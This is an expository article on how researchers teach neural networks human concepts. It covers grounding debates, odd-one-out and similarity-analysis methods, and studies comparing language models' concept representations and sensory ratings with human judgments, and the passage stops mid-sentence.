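# Teaching Machines Human Concepts: Language, Other Forms of Supervision, and Their Limits

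## What does it mean for a machine's concept to match a human category?

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots, sort what they process into categories. These categories form during training, as an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the network's output, and are not written in by a programmer. They may or may not match the categories people use, such as "animal", "chair" or "promise". Teaching a machine human concepts means arranging the training so that they do match. Researchers usually use language for this, in the form of labels, captions, descriptions, explanations or instructions, because people have already put so many of their categories into words. They also train networks on judgments of how alike two things are, brain recordings, demonstrations of a task, and what a robot picks up through its own body.

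To tell whether these teaching methods work, we need to know what it means for a machine's concept to match a human category. This is hard to define because a network can produce the right word and mostly the right answers while the pattern behind the word tracks something no person would call by that name.

### Concepts as directions

A network converts each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the input's representation there. We can picture this list, or vector, as a point. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, specify a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Distances and angles work there much as they do on paper. If two photographs have nearly the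 same point at one layer, the later layers receive almost no information that distinguishes them.

Language models do something similar with text. They split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and adjust the vectors while learning to predict the next token. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up close together (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The position of "dog", unlike its spelling, therefore reflects how people use the word.

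In such a system, a concept is an internal pattern that the network uses to treat some things alike. The pattern is often a direction in this space, described by a list of weights $w$ as long as the representation $x$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, $w \cdot x$, which is higher for inputs that lie farther along the direction. Inputs that score above some threshold fall under the concept. The concept's name comes from the human-labelled examples used to fit $w$, not from this arithmetic, and the fit guarantees only that $w$ separates those examples.

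A machine's concept can fit the labels on its training examples without matching the human category, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) showed. The researchers picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They took features from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression to them, which amounts to finding one direction and a threshold. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "Wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

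The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the ten were correct; the errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 named the snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each image the classifier had relied on, three trusted it and 25 named the snow.

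This classifier was made bad on purpose, which retellings tend to omit. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, list it beside unintended failures, such as the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Their conclusion that a shared label is weak evidence of a shared concept still holds, because similar mismatches occur in models that nobody designed to fail. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, extracted from VGG-16 a dimension that looked like "animal", since animals dominated its highest-scoring images. When they compared it with the corresponding human dimension, they found that some plain pictures of animals scored very low and some pictures of cages and mesh scored high, presumably because animals in photographs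 are so often behind cages or mesh.

### Two senses of grounding

People who work on this problem say that a concept or a word needs "grounding", and they mean at least two things by it.

The older meaning concerns the link between a symbol and the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. Any interpretation of the symbols comes from people. Harnad compared the program's position to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese. A person who already knows another language and has some experience of the world might decipher it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, whose position resembles the program's.

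Harnad proposed building up from the senses. A system would keep "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of what objects project onto its sensors, and "categorical" representations, which filter those copies down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from non-members. Names would attach to the categorical representations. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to sensory input in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from a description alone, such as "a horse with stripes."

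The symbol grounding problem has lasted longer than the programs that prompted it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats it as a constraint on intelligent systems, and holds that a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols if its representations are connected to one another by statistical association and to nothing physical or experiential. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that using vectors instead of symbols does not seem to help, since it replaces words linked only to other words with numbers linked only to other numbers. But they think the problem can be solved, and that some language models, particularly ones tuned on human feedback, already have the right causal and historical relations to the world. They also reject Harnad's remedy of tying words to sensory images. They argue that this links one internal representation to another and leaves open what connects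 the image to anything outside the system.

The disagreement over grounding is partly about what the word means. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, which link a representation to things in the world (referential), to sensory and motor representations (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to a store of facts (epistemic), and to the understanding that speakers negotiate in conversation (communicative). Communicative grounding comes closest to what matters when teaching a machine human concepts, because two speakers may each have a word firmly linked to the world, but to different things, and then they have to work out a common reference.

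Grounding in the newer sense links an internal concept to a human category, and a system can have it without grounding in Harnad's sense, or the reverse. The snow detector has a strong causal link to the world, since light from real snow reaches a camera, becomes pixels and raises a score. Its only fault is that people labeled it "wolf". The dictionary's entries follow human categories closely because people wrote them, but nothing in the book has ever been in contact with a wolf.

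### Why pointing and naming are not enough

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that examples can never fully fix what a word refers to. Suppose a linguist is working on a language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean a brief temporal stage of a rabbit, or a collection of undetached rabbit parts. Both are present wherever there is a rabbit, and anyone who points at one of the three points at all of them, so seeing more rabbits won't help the linguist choose between the hypotheses. The linguist could ask whether this is the *same* gavagai as before, but would first need to know which native expression means "same", and a translator can make any of the hypotheses fit the answers by changing the translation of that expression.

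Not all philosophers accept Quine's view. One objection appeals to how words combine. If "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, "white gavagai" ought to be true of a brown rabbit with one white foot, so a native speaker's refusal to say it there is evidence against that translation. A defender of Quine can reply by retranslating "white" as well, but such changes make the dictionary ever stranger. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) traces a debate of this kind, in which Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor offer putative counterexamples and Crispin Wright proposes fixes.

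Rane and colleagues apply the argument to AI. If behaviour underdetermines what a human speaker means, they argue, a chatbot's fluent English tells us even less about what it means. That seems right, but Quine's case differs from the snow case. A photograph of a wolf on grass distinguishes "wolf" from "snow", so better data can correct that confusion, though the machine may then rely on another feature that happens to appear with wolves in every training picture. No photograph can distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages. The difference doesn't matter for labelling pictures, but it would matter if the machine had to count, since a minute of video with one rabbit in it contains a great many rabbit stages.

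### Agreement on cases, on similarity and in use

The counting example suggests that we should distinguish several claims that "match" can make. A machine and people *agree on cases* when they apply the concept to the same things. They *agree on similarity* when they judge the same things to be similar or dissimilar. They *agree in use* when the concept plays the same part in the machine's inferences and actions as in a person's.

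Harnad had already distinguished judging which category a case belongs to from judging similarity. Identifying a horse takes an absolute judgment, such as that this animal is a horse and that one is a mule. When people discriminate between two animals, they make a relative judgment about how alike the two are, which they can do without knowing what either animal is.

A network can sort pictures into the right categories and still misjudge how similar those categories are. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and networks pick the odd picture out of three. When two pictures came from one class and the third from another, networks trained on class labels and networks trained to match images with text gave the human answer 82 to 94 percent of the time, about as often as people agree with each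 other. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, one of the label-trained networks, ViT-B, gave the human answer only 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Its representations of lizards were close to those of certain plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

A machine and a person can likewise agree on which things are similar but use a concept differently. Rane and colleagues recall a classic finding that a young child who watches someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one concludes that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult would point to the same things as juice, and no doubt both would say that juice is more like milk than like sand, but they will have trouble agreeing on a fair share. A machine could have the same problem with "promise". It might sort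 utterances into promises and non-promises as people do, and place promises near vows and far from weather forecasts, yet make a promise without this affecting what it does next. Neither a sorting test nor a similarity test would detect this mismatch. Detecting it requires examining how the machine uses the concept, for instance by reading the concept out of the network's activations or by altering it to see whether behaviour changes. This kind of mismatch is the most likely to matter if someone gives the machine a goal in human words.

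The three are not levels that each include the ones below. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue where English has one, so a Russian speaker and an English speaker could agree closely about how similar different shades are and still sort them under different names.

### Measuring similarity

Most of the evidence about agreement on similarity comes from two tools, the odd-one-out task and representational similarity analysis (RSA).

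In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which also marks the other two as the most similar pair. To get a network's answer, experimenters take its vector representations $x_1, x_2, x_3$ of three images and compute the similarity $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ of each pair. The odd one out is the image that is not in the most similar pair. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its answer matches the human one.

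The task needs no rating scale or vocabulary, but it requires many judgments. The standard collection, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects, and *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* reports that a full table of human similarities would require 1.06 billion triplets. Researchers have gathered about 4.7 million from some 12,000 people and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

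RSA compares two systems. For each one, the analyst makes a table with the same items along the top and down the side, and enters in each cell how far apart the system places that pair. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this table the representational dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal is zero because no item differs from itself. The analyst then correlates the two tables. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing distances avoids having to say which unit of a network corresponds to which neuron or patch of brain, as a direct comparison of activity patterns would require. Human choices can also be entered in such a table. For *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres*, researchers used trials in which people picked the odd one out of three items. They entered a 1 between the odd item and each of the other two, entered a 0 between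 those two, and combined the entries over all trials.

A small example shows how the tools can give different results. A dog, a wolf, a lizard and a leaf make six pairs, which people and a machine can each rank from closest (1) to farthest (6). Suppose the machine's ranking matches the human one except that the lizard-leaf pair has moved up to second place.

| Pair | People | Machine | Difference |
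|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog–lizard | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| wolf–lizard | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| lizard–leaf | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–leaf | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| wolf–leaf | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With $n$ pairs and rank differences $d$ it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83.$$

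Although that looks like a good match, the machine gets two of the four possible triplets wrong. Given the dog, the lizard and the leaf, people choose the leaf as the odd one out because the dog and the lizard are the closest pair. The machine puts the lizard closest to the leaf, so it chooses the dog. It makes the same error when the wolf replaces the dog. In both cases it misses the distinction between animals and plants, which is the one a person would least expect it to miss. In a real table, with some 1.7 million pairs for the THINGS objects, misplacing one lizard would have no visible effect on the correlation.

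Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between VGG-16's table and the human one. They then modelled the choices of both the network and people using several dozen dimensions each, such as "food-related", "round" or "green". Raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while far more of the network's dimensions concerned how things look or mixed the two. On a sizable fraction of triplets, the network and people gave the same answer based on quite different dimensions. Such agreement should last only as long as things that look alike are also the same kind of thing.

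### The target also moves

Human categories are graded and vary between people, so they are not the fixed standard assumed so far. Most English speakers consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and people hesitate over whether a beanbag is a chair. People also understand the same word differently. Rane and colleagues note that "apple" may bring to mind a sweet red one or a tart green one without much harm to conversation, while differences over "democracy" do more harm. "Motion", another of their examples, meant such different things to Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists that the two could hardly have argued about it productively. When much depends on a category, people build institutions to keep it stable. *What General Intelligence Requires* gives the example of the law, with its rules of evidence and its doctrines about when something remains the same thing over time.

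How similar people judge two items to be depends on what else they are comparing them with. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people matched chrome with moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Their judgments also depend on the question. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate triplet-task instructions for appearance, concept (what an item is for and how one would use it) and context, assuming that "most similar" has a different answer under each. A machine that groups a lizard with a leaf gives a defensible answer if the question is about colour, but a poor one if it is about kinds. If the instructions don't specify which is meant, people's answers may mix the two in proportions the experimenter doesn't control.

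People differ even when they are asked the same question. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four responses to each of 1,218 triplets of wood samples. All four agreed on 47 percent of the triplets, three of the four agreed on 36 percent, and the responses split evenly on the remaining 17 percent. Random answers would have been unanimous on only one triplet in eight, so people do share a standard. But the evenly split triplets provide no single human answer to compare with a machine's.

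It is therefore sensible to compare a model's score with how well people agree with one another, which researchers call the noise ceiling. For the THINGS triplets, the ceiling is about 67 percent. On the triplets of Muttenthaler and colleagues, it is 62 percent for broadly different categories, 66 percent for fine distinctions within a category, and 89 percent for class boundaries. The best of their off-the-shelf vision networks reached 57 percent on the broad triplets, which is more than four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. ViT-B reached 36 percent, about a tenth of the way.

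A network can score above this ceiling, which is the rate at which people agree with each other. After Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained their networks on human-like judgments, scores on the broad triplets rose past it, to between 66 and 69 percent. This is possible because the scoring compares the network's answer with the majority's. If people split 60 to 40 on a triplet, a network that sides with the majority is marked correct, while two people drawn at random from the same group would agree only 52 percent of the time.

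## Which human concepts can be learned from text alone?

A language model trained only on text must get whatever concept of "wolf" it has from sentences in which people have used the word. It cannot confuse wolves with snowy backgrounds in photos, as the classifier in the previous section did, but it can confuse them with other things people often mention alongside wolves. How well its concepts match human ones depends on how much of what people know about a thing is reflected in how they write about it.

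### How predicting words gives them a geometry

Training on text relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris (1954). Models trained to predict the next word use this regularity without anyone having to tabulate contexts.

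Take a text that begins "The wolf began to". The network looks up a vector for each token, and its layers combine these into a single vector $h$ that represents the context so far. The network also stores an output vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. It converts the match between $h$ and each output vector into a probability:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

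Suppose the next word in the text is "howl". The training algorithm computes a penalty, $-\log p(\text{howl} \mid \text{context})$, which is small if the network gave "howl" a high probability, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce it. The change in $h$ that reduces the penalty fastest points along

$$u_{\text{howl}} - \sum_v p(v \mid \text{context})\, u_v ,$$

which is towards the vector of the word that actually came next and away from the average of the words the network expected. The algorithm also moves $u_{\text{howl}}$ towards $h$.

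Elsewhere in the training data, "The dog began to" precedes many of the same words as "The wolf began to", such as "growl" and "run". The algorithm therefore moves the vectors of the two contexts towards the same places. Since those vectors depend on the vectors for "wolf" and "dog", the algorithm moves the word vectors in similar directions too, and after billions of steps they lie close together. The vector for "committee" ends up elsewhere because different words follow "The committee began to".

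The same mechanism works poorly for opposites. Soup can be too hot or too cold, and nearly every sentence that fits one word also fits the other. Yang and colleagues give an example from BERT, an older text-only model that fills in blanks. For the missing word in a sentence about hummingbirds, it gave "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" 0.13. They also collected 349 triples such as small, little and big, and checked whether a model's vector for a word was closer to its synonym's vector than to its antonym's. The models were right 50 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and BERT did best. Any current chatbot will correctly say that hummingbirds are tiny, so a network can store such a fact without it much affecting the distance between two words' vectors.

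### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of training on text alone can teach a machine meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. A doesn't notice while they are only chatting. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the cable.

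The argument behind the story has three premises, two of which are definitions in *Climbing towards NLU*:

1. A language model is a system trained only to predict strings, so it receives nothing but linguistic form.
2. Meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
3. A learner that observes only one side of a relation cannot work out the relation.

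If all three hold, a language model cannot learn meaning.

Today's chatbots don't fit the definition of a language model, because companies also train them on people's ratings of their answers, on tasks with checkable solutions and, in most cases, on images. The argument applies directly only to base models, which are trained solely to predict text.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition of meaning as reference. They defend a conceptual-role view, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its part in thinking. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns, and someone who understands "promise" expects the promised thing to happen and blames the speaker if it doesn't. Text records many such connections, so a system that predicts text well may have picked up the right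 roles. The view still has difficulty explaining reference, because two sets of things could be related among themselves in the same way, and roles alone would not settle which set a speaker had in mind. But it makes part of the dispute an empirical question about whether a model learns the same roles humans do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters but deny that a model is cut off from the things words refer to. Rabbits caused people to write about rabbits, and that writing shaped the model's vectors. People rely on such causal chains too: we can refer to Aristotle because our use of the name descends, through many speakers, from people who knew him. A causal chain isn't enough, because any internal state has countless causes. On their account, the state must also have acquired the function of tracking a particular thing, by being kept because it tracked that thing. Prediction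 training mostly rewards states for tracking what people are likely to write. Tuning on human feedback can reward answers for being true, so that some states acquire the function of tracking what the answers are about. Their case is therefore stronger for tuned models, though how strong depends on whether the raters rewarded true answers or merely convincing ones.

The bear example is no longer much of a test, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Their training text contains far more about both than two islanders would ever send over a cable. The story therefore fails as a prediction about behaviour, though Bender and Koller can reply that good advice is still only form. For teaching machines human concepts, it matters more which groupings and similarities machines can learn from text, and experiments can test this without settling what meaning is.

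### Concepts recovered from definitions

A single word can name more than one concept, as "bat" names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore used definitions. They showed a model a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word it describes, then a new description followed only by an arrow. A person who read "Earth's natural satellite" would think of the moon before writing the word. By analogy, the researchers took the vector in the model's second-to-last layer at the final arrow as its representation of the concept.

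The experiments used base models, chiefly LLaMA3-70B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. From descriptions of objects in the THINGS collection, LLaMA3-70B produced the right word 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. The model did more than copy its examples. When one example paired the test description with a random letter or a wrong word, the model at first repeated the error, but it switched to the right word as correct examples of other concepts were added.

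The concepts also kept their arrangement when the examples changed. Using representational similarity analysis, the researchers found a correlation of 0.80 between the arrangements after one example and after 120, and of 0.97 between those after 24 and after 120. Among the 67 models they tested, those whose arrangement was closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on other language and reasoning tasks.

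They then used the vectors to predict human judgments, and compared them with FastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B concepts | FastText word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings of 999 word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS | 52% | 43% |
| Sorting 962 objects into 23 categories | 91% | 78% |

Agreement of 91 percent on cases is high. On the odd-one-out task, the model scored a little over halfway between guessing and the human ceiling. That score is respectable for a system without vision, since the people were looking at photographs.

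Word vectors learned from text also captured differences of degree. To rate animals by size, the researchers subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and measured how far each other animal lay along the resulting direction. They did the same for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed of animals, and the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. The correlation was lowest for clothing rated by age.

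For the brain comparison, they used scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 of the objects. For each small volume of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum of the entries in the concept vector and tested whether it predicted activity for objects left out of the fit. It predicted activity across much of the visual cortex, best in regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces, places and bodies. It also predicted some activity in V1, the first cortical stage of vision. This doesn't show that the model has learned in any detail how things look, because photographs of the same kind of object tend to resemble one another, and a vector that only identifies the kind would also predict some early visual activity.

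Vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices explained activity in V1 and its neighbour V2 that the language model's vectors did not. Similarly, the model did worst on the odd-one-out task where people had chosen by colour or texture. Ningyu Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without real-world grounding. Their results support this conclusion for an object's category and many of its measurable properties, but much less for its colour and texture.

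Some of this information may barely exist in text. People blind from birth are a partial comparison, though touch and hearing give them much that a language model lacks. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones sorting animals by colour. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that GPT-4's colour associations agreed well with people's for "lion" and "peach" and poorly for "shoes" and "bird". People also agree less with each other about words that have no particular colour, so there isn't always a shared human answer for a model to match.

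### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

The most systematic study of what text leaves out is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues (2025). They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that psychologists had already used with people. The Glasgow norms, from 829 participants, cover seven dimensions that are not tied to a specific sense or movement, including how pleasant, exciting, concrete or large a thing is. The Lancaster norms, from 3,500 participants, cover how much people experience a thing through each of six senses (including interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state) and through actions of five parts of the body.

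The models received nearly the same instructions as the participants. The researchers first asked the model how much it experienced a word through the senses. It responded that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience the word that way.

The researchers used agreement between people as their standard. For each dimension, they compared the correlations between pairs of individual people's ratings with the correlations between a person's ratings and a model's. They counted a match when they found no credible evidence that the model's ratings agreed with a person's less than another person's did.

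| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The decline from top to bottom is clear, and the statistics if anything understate it, because differences are easier to miss with less data. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for the Glasgow dimensions but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part. The decline also persisted when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

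GPT-4 was the only model in the table to match people on any of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions. For touch, vision and actions of the hand and arm, its ratings were on average closer to a person's than another person's were. This makes it hard to argue that text lacks the information altogether, unless GPT-4 got it from somewhere else. Qihui Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 got it from images.

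They suggest that movement may have come out worst because people describe movements less often than sensations, or because movement concepts depend more on having a body. The test format may also have contributed, since the human participants saw a diagram of the five body parts while the models got a description in words. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a later evaluation of many language models, left out the body-part ratings because of this difference.

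### Newer models on the same kind of test

OpenAI and Google have replaced all four of these models several times since the researchers collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023. The researchers later tested DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, and report that it performed about as well as GPT-4, with the same weakness on sensory and motor features.

Newer models do not always match people more closely. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the eleven Lancaster dimensions. Its correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.51 and was slightly negative for vision (−0.08). They then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven dimensions, and the correlation between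 the model's and people's tables of distances rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

The fine-tuned model did well on words whose ratings it had never received, so it must have generalised. It probably already held much of the relevant information but had not learned how to express it on the rating scale. The results from two other versions fit this explanation. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone brought the English table to 0.58 and also improved the motor dimensions. Training in a question-and-answer format changed little, which suggests that the model was learning how to rate as much as what things feel like.

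Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion and morality. Larger models did better. The best model's average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87, so the gap on ratings has become fairly small.

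The gap between models and people is much larger when the prompt doesn't name a dimension. The researchers also gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "theory" or "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind, a task psychologists had previously given people. They sorted the responses into four types: sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and purely verbal associations. For each type, they checked whether the words that elicited it from people also elicited it from a model. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97. Inner states and emotions made up 32.5 percent of people's responses but 13.5 percent of GPT-5.4's, while verbal associations made up 26 percent of people's and 45 percent of GPT-5.4's. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled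 people.

Different instructions did not close this gap, and the match got worse when the researchers told the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing. However, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that a single sensory word in the prompt moves a text-only model's representations closer to those of networks trained on images or sound. Models seem to have learned which concepts involve feelings and the senses, but to make little use of this knowledge unless prompted. In the previous section's terms, this is a shortfall more in use than in similarity.

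We can no longer use frontier models like these to study what can be learned from text alone, because their makers also train them on images. We have to use older or smaller models, or compare models trained with and without images.

### What instruction tuning and images change

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, made such a comparison across 77 open models. They chose 128 everyday objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used each model's answers, not its internal vectors, to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, where objects the model often judged similar lay close together. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's arrangement to fit one derived from human choices, and scored the model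 by $R^2$, the share of human variance its arrangement explained.

The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature of a model contributes when the others stay fixed. Instruction tuning, the further training on example requests and good answers that turns a base model into an assistant, contributed most (coefficient 0.13, $p<0.001$). Wider layers and a longer maximum input also helped, with coefficients of 0.04 to 0.05. Models with more parameters or more training text had higher scores when the researchers considered each factor alone, but neither factor contributed reliably once the regression included everything else. General ability was not enough either, since several open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people better than GPT-5.4 did.

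Instruction tuning drew objects of the same category closer together and pushed different categories apart. A few developers publish their models at successive stages of training. In these models, the match with people improved after training on example answers and after training on preferences between answers, but changed little after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The effect of instruction tuning also appeared in a separate set of 213 emotion words.

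Part of this may be better test-taking. The score depends on answering thousands of questions in a fixed format, so a base model that responds erratically will appear to have muddled concepts. Models that scored well on an instruction-following test also tended to match people better (r = 0.68). The base models in the reverse-dictionary study had clear human-like categories when the researchers gave them worked examples instead of instructions. When Chlapanis and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of two models in the same format, the base versions came closer to people's free associations, at 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B. The examples they had to show the base models may have influenced the result. Still, instruction tuning seems to help a model judge similarity on request while making its unprompted output slightly less human.

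The two large studies seem to contradict each other on whether training on images helps. In the regression by Studdiford and colleagues, training on images as well as text lowered the match with people (coefficient −0.10, $p<0.05$), though it had no effect when they considered it alone. Qihui Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images, gained most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the dimensions most closely related to vision. The strength of a dimension's link to vision explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 percent in Gemini's.

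The two studies measured different things. One looked at how much people experience a thing by sight, and the other at how similar things are, such as a banjo and a car. Similarity depends mostly on what kinds of things they are, which text already conveys well. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on images. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and few of the 77 open models had trained on images, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, also did about as well as GPT-4, which weakens the case for images.

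It is fairer to compare a text model with a version to which developers have added vision, and in these comparisons the benefit of vision is small or absent. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 questions that people can answer by imagining a scene, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Across four pairs of models, the versions with vision averaged 2.3 percentage points higher. On the synonym and antonym test, they did no better than the text-only versions. In the ratings collected by Chlapanis and colleagues, the text-only Qwen3 8B reached 0.70 and its counterpart with vision 0.52, although the two may also differ in other training. Adding pictures to a finished text model appears to do little for its word concepts. These results don't cover the reverse case, in which a vision network is trained on captions.

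### Broad categories and typical members

The category "bird" includes penguins and excludes bats, and some birds are better examples of it than others. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models capture both the boundaries of categories and how typical each member is. They digitised three classic sets of human judgments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the internal vectors of more than 40 models.

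The test of category boundaries used k-means, an algorithm that divided the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using only the models' vectors. The clusters were scored against the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Broad categories are apparently among the easier things to learn from text.

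Shani and colleagues tested whether language models capture how typical an item is of its category. They measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", lay to the vector for its category, "bird", and correlated this closeness with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind behind today's chatbots. They infer that models miss the structure inside a category.

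That may be too strong, because the closeness of two word vectors is only one way a model could encode typicality. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* reports that when ChatGPT was asked to rate how typical items were, as if it were a participant, its ratings correlated moderately with people's on average, though weakly for birds in two languages. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge how typical books were of their genres and tweets of the Democratic or Republican party. Its scores agreed with human judgments at least as well as those of earlier methods that needed special training. Shani and colleagues could not test such closed models, because their method requires access to the vectors. As with the sensory ratings, asking a model directly reveals more than comparing its word vectors.

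Their best-known claim is that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a division of items $X$ into groups $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot D .$$

The first term is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 1 bit if they form two groups of four and 3 bits if each has its own group. The second term, $D$, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and $\beta$ is its weight. A low total means few, tight groups. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep richer distinctions.

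The comparison favours the models because k-means is designed to find groups that make $D$ small, and people did not devise categories such as "furniture" for that purpose. Clusters fitted to a set of vectors should score better than almost any categories drawn up for other reasons, whether or not the model compresses more than a person. The findings on boundaries and typicality do not depend on this score.

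Two members of the same team have since tried to change what models learn. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, start from a peculiarity of next-word prediction. If the training text reads "this sticker can be placed here", the algorithm penalises the probability that a model gives to "attached" or "put", although either would do. They collected such contextual synonyms from the model's own predictions and replaced the usual penalty for nouns, verbs and adjectives, wholly or in part, with

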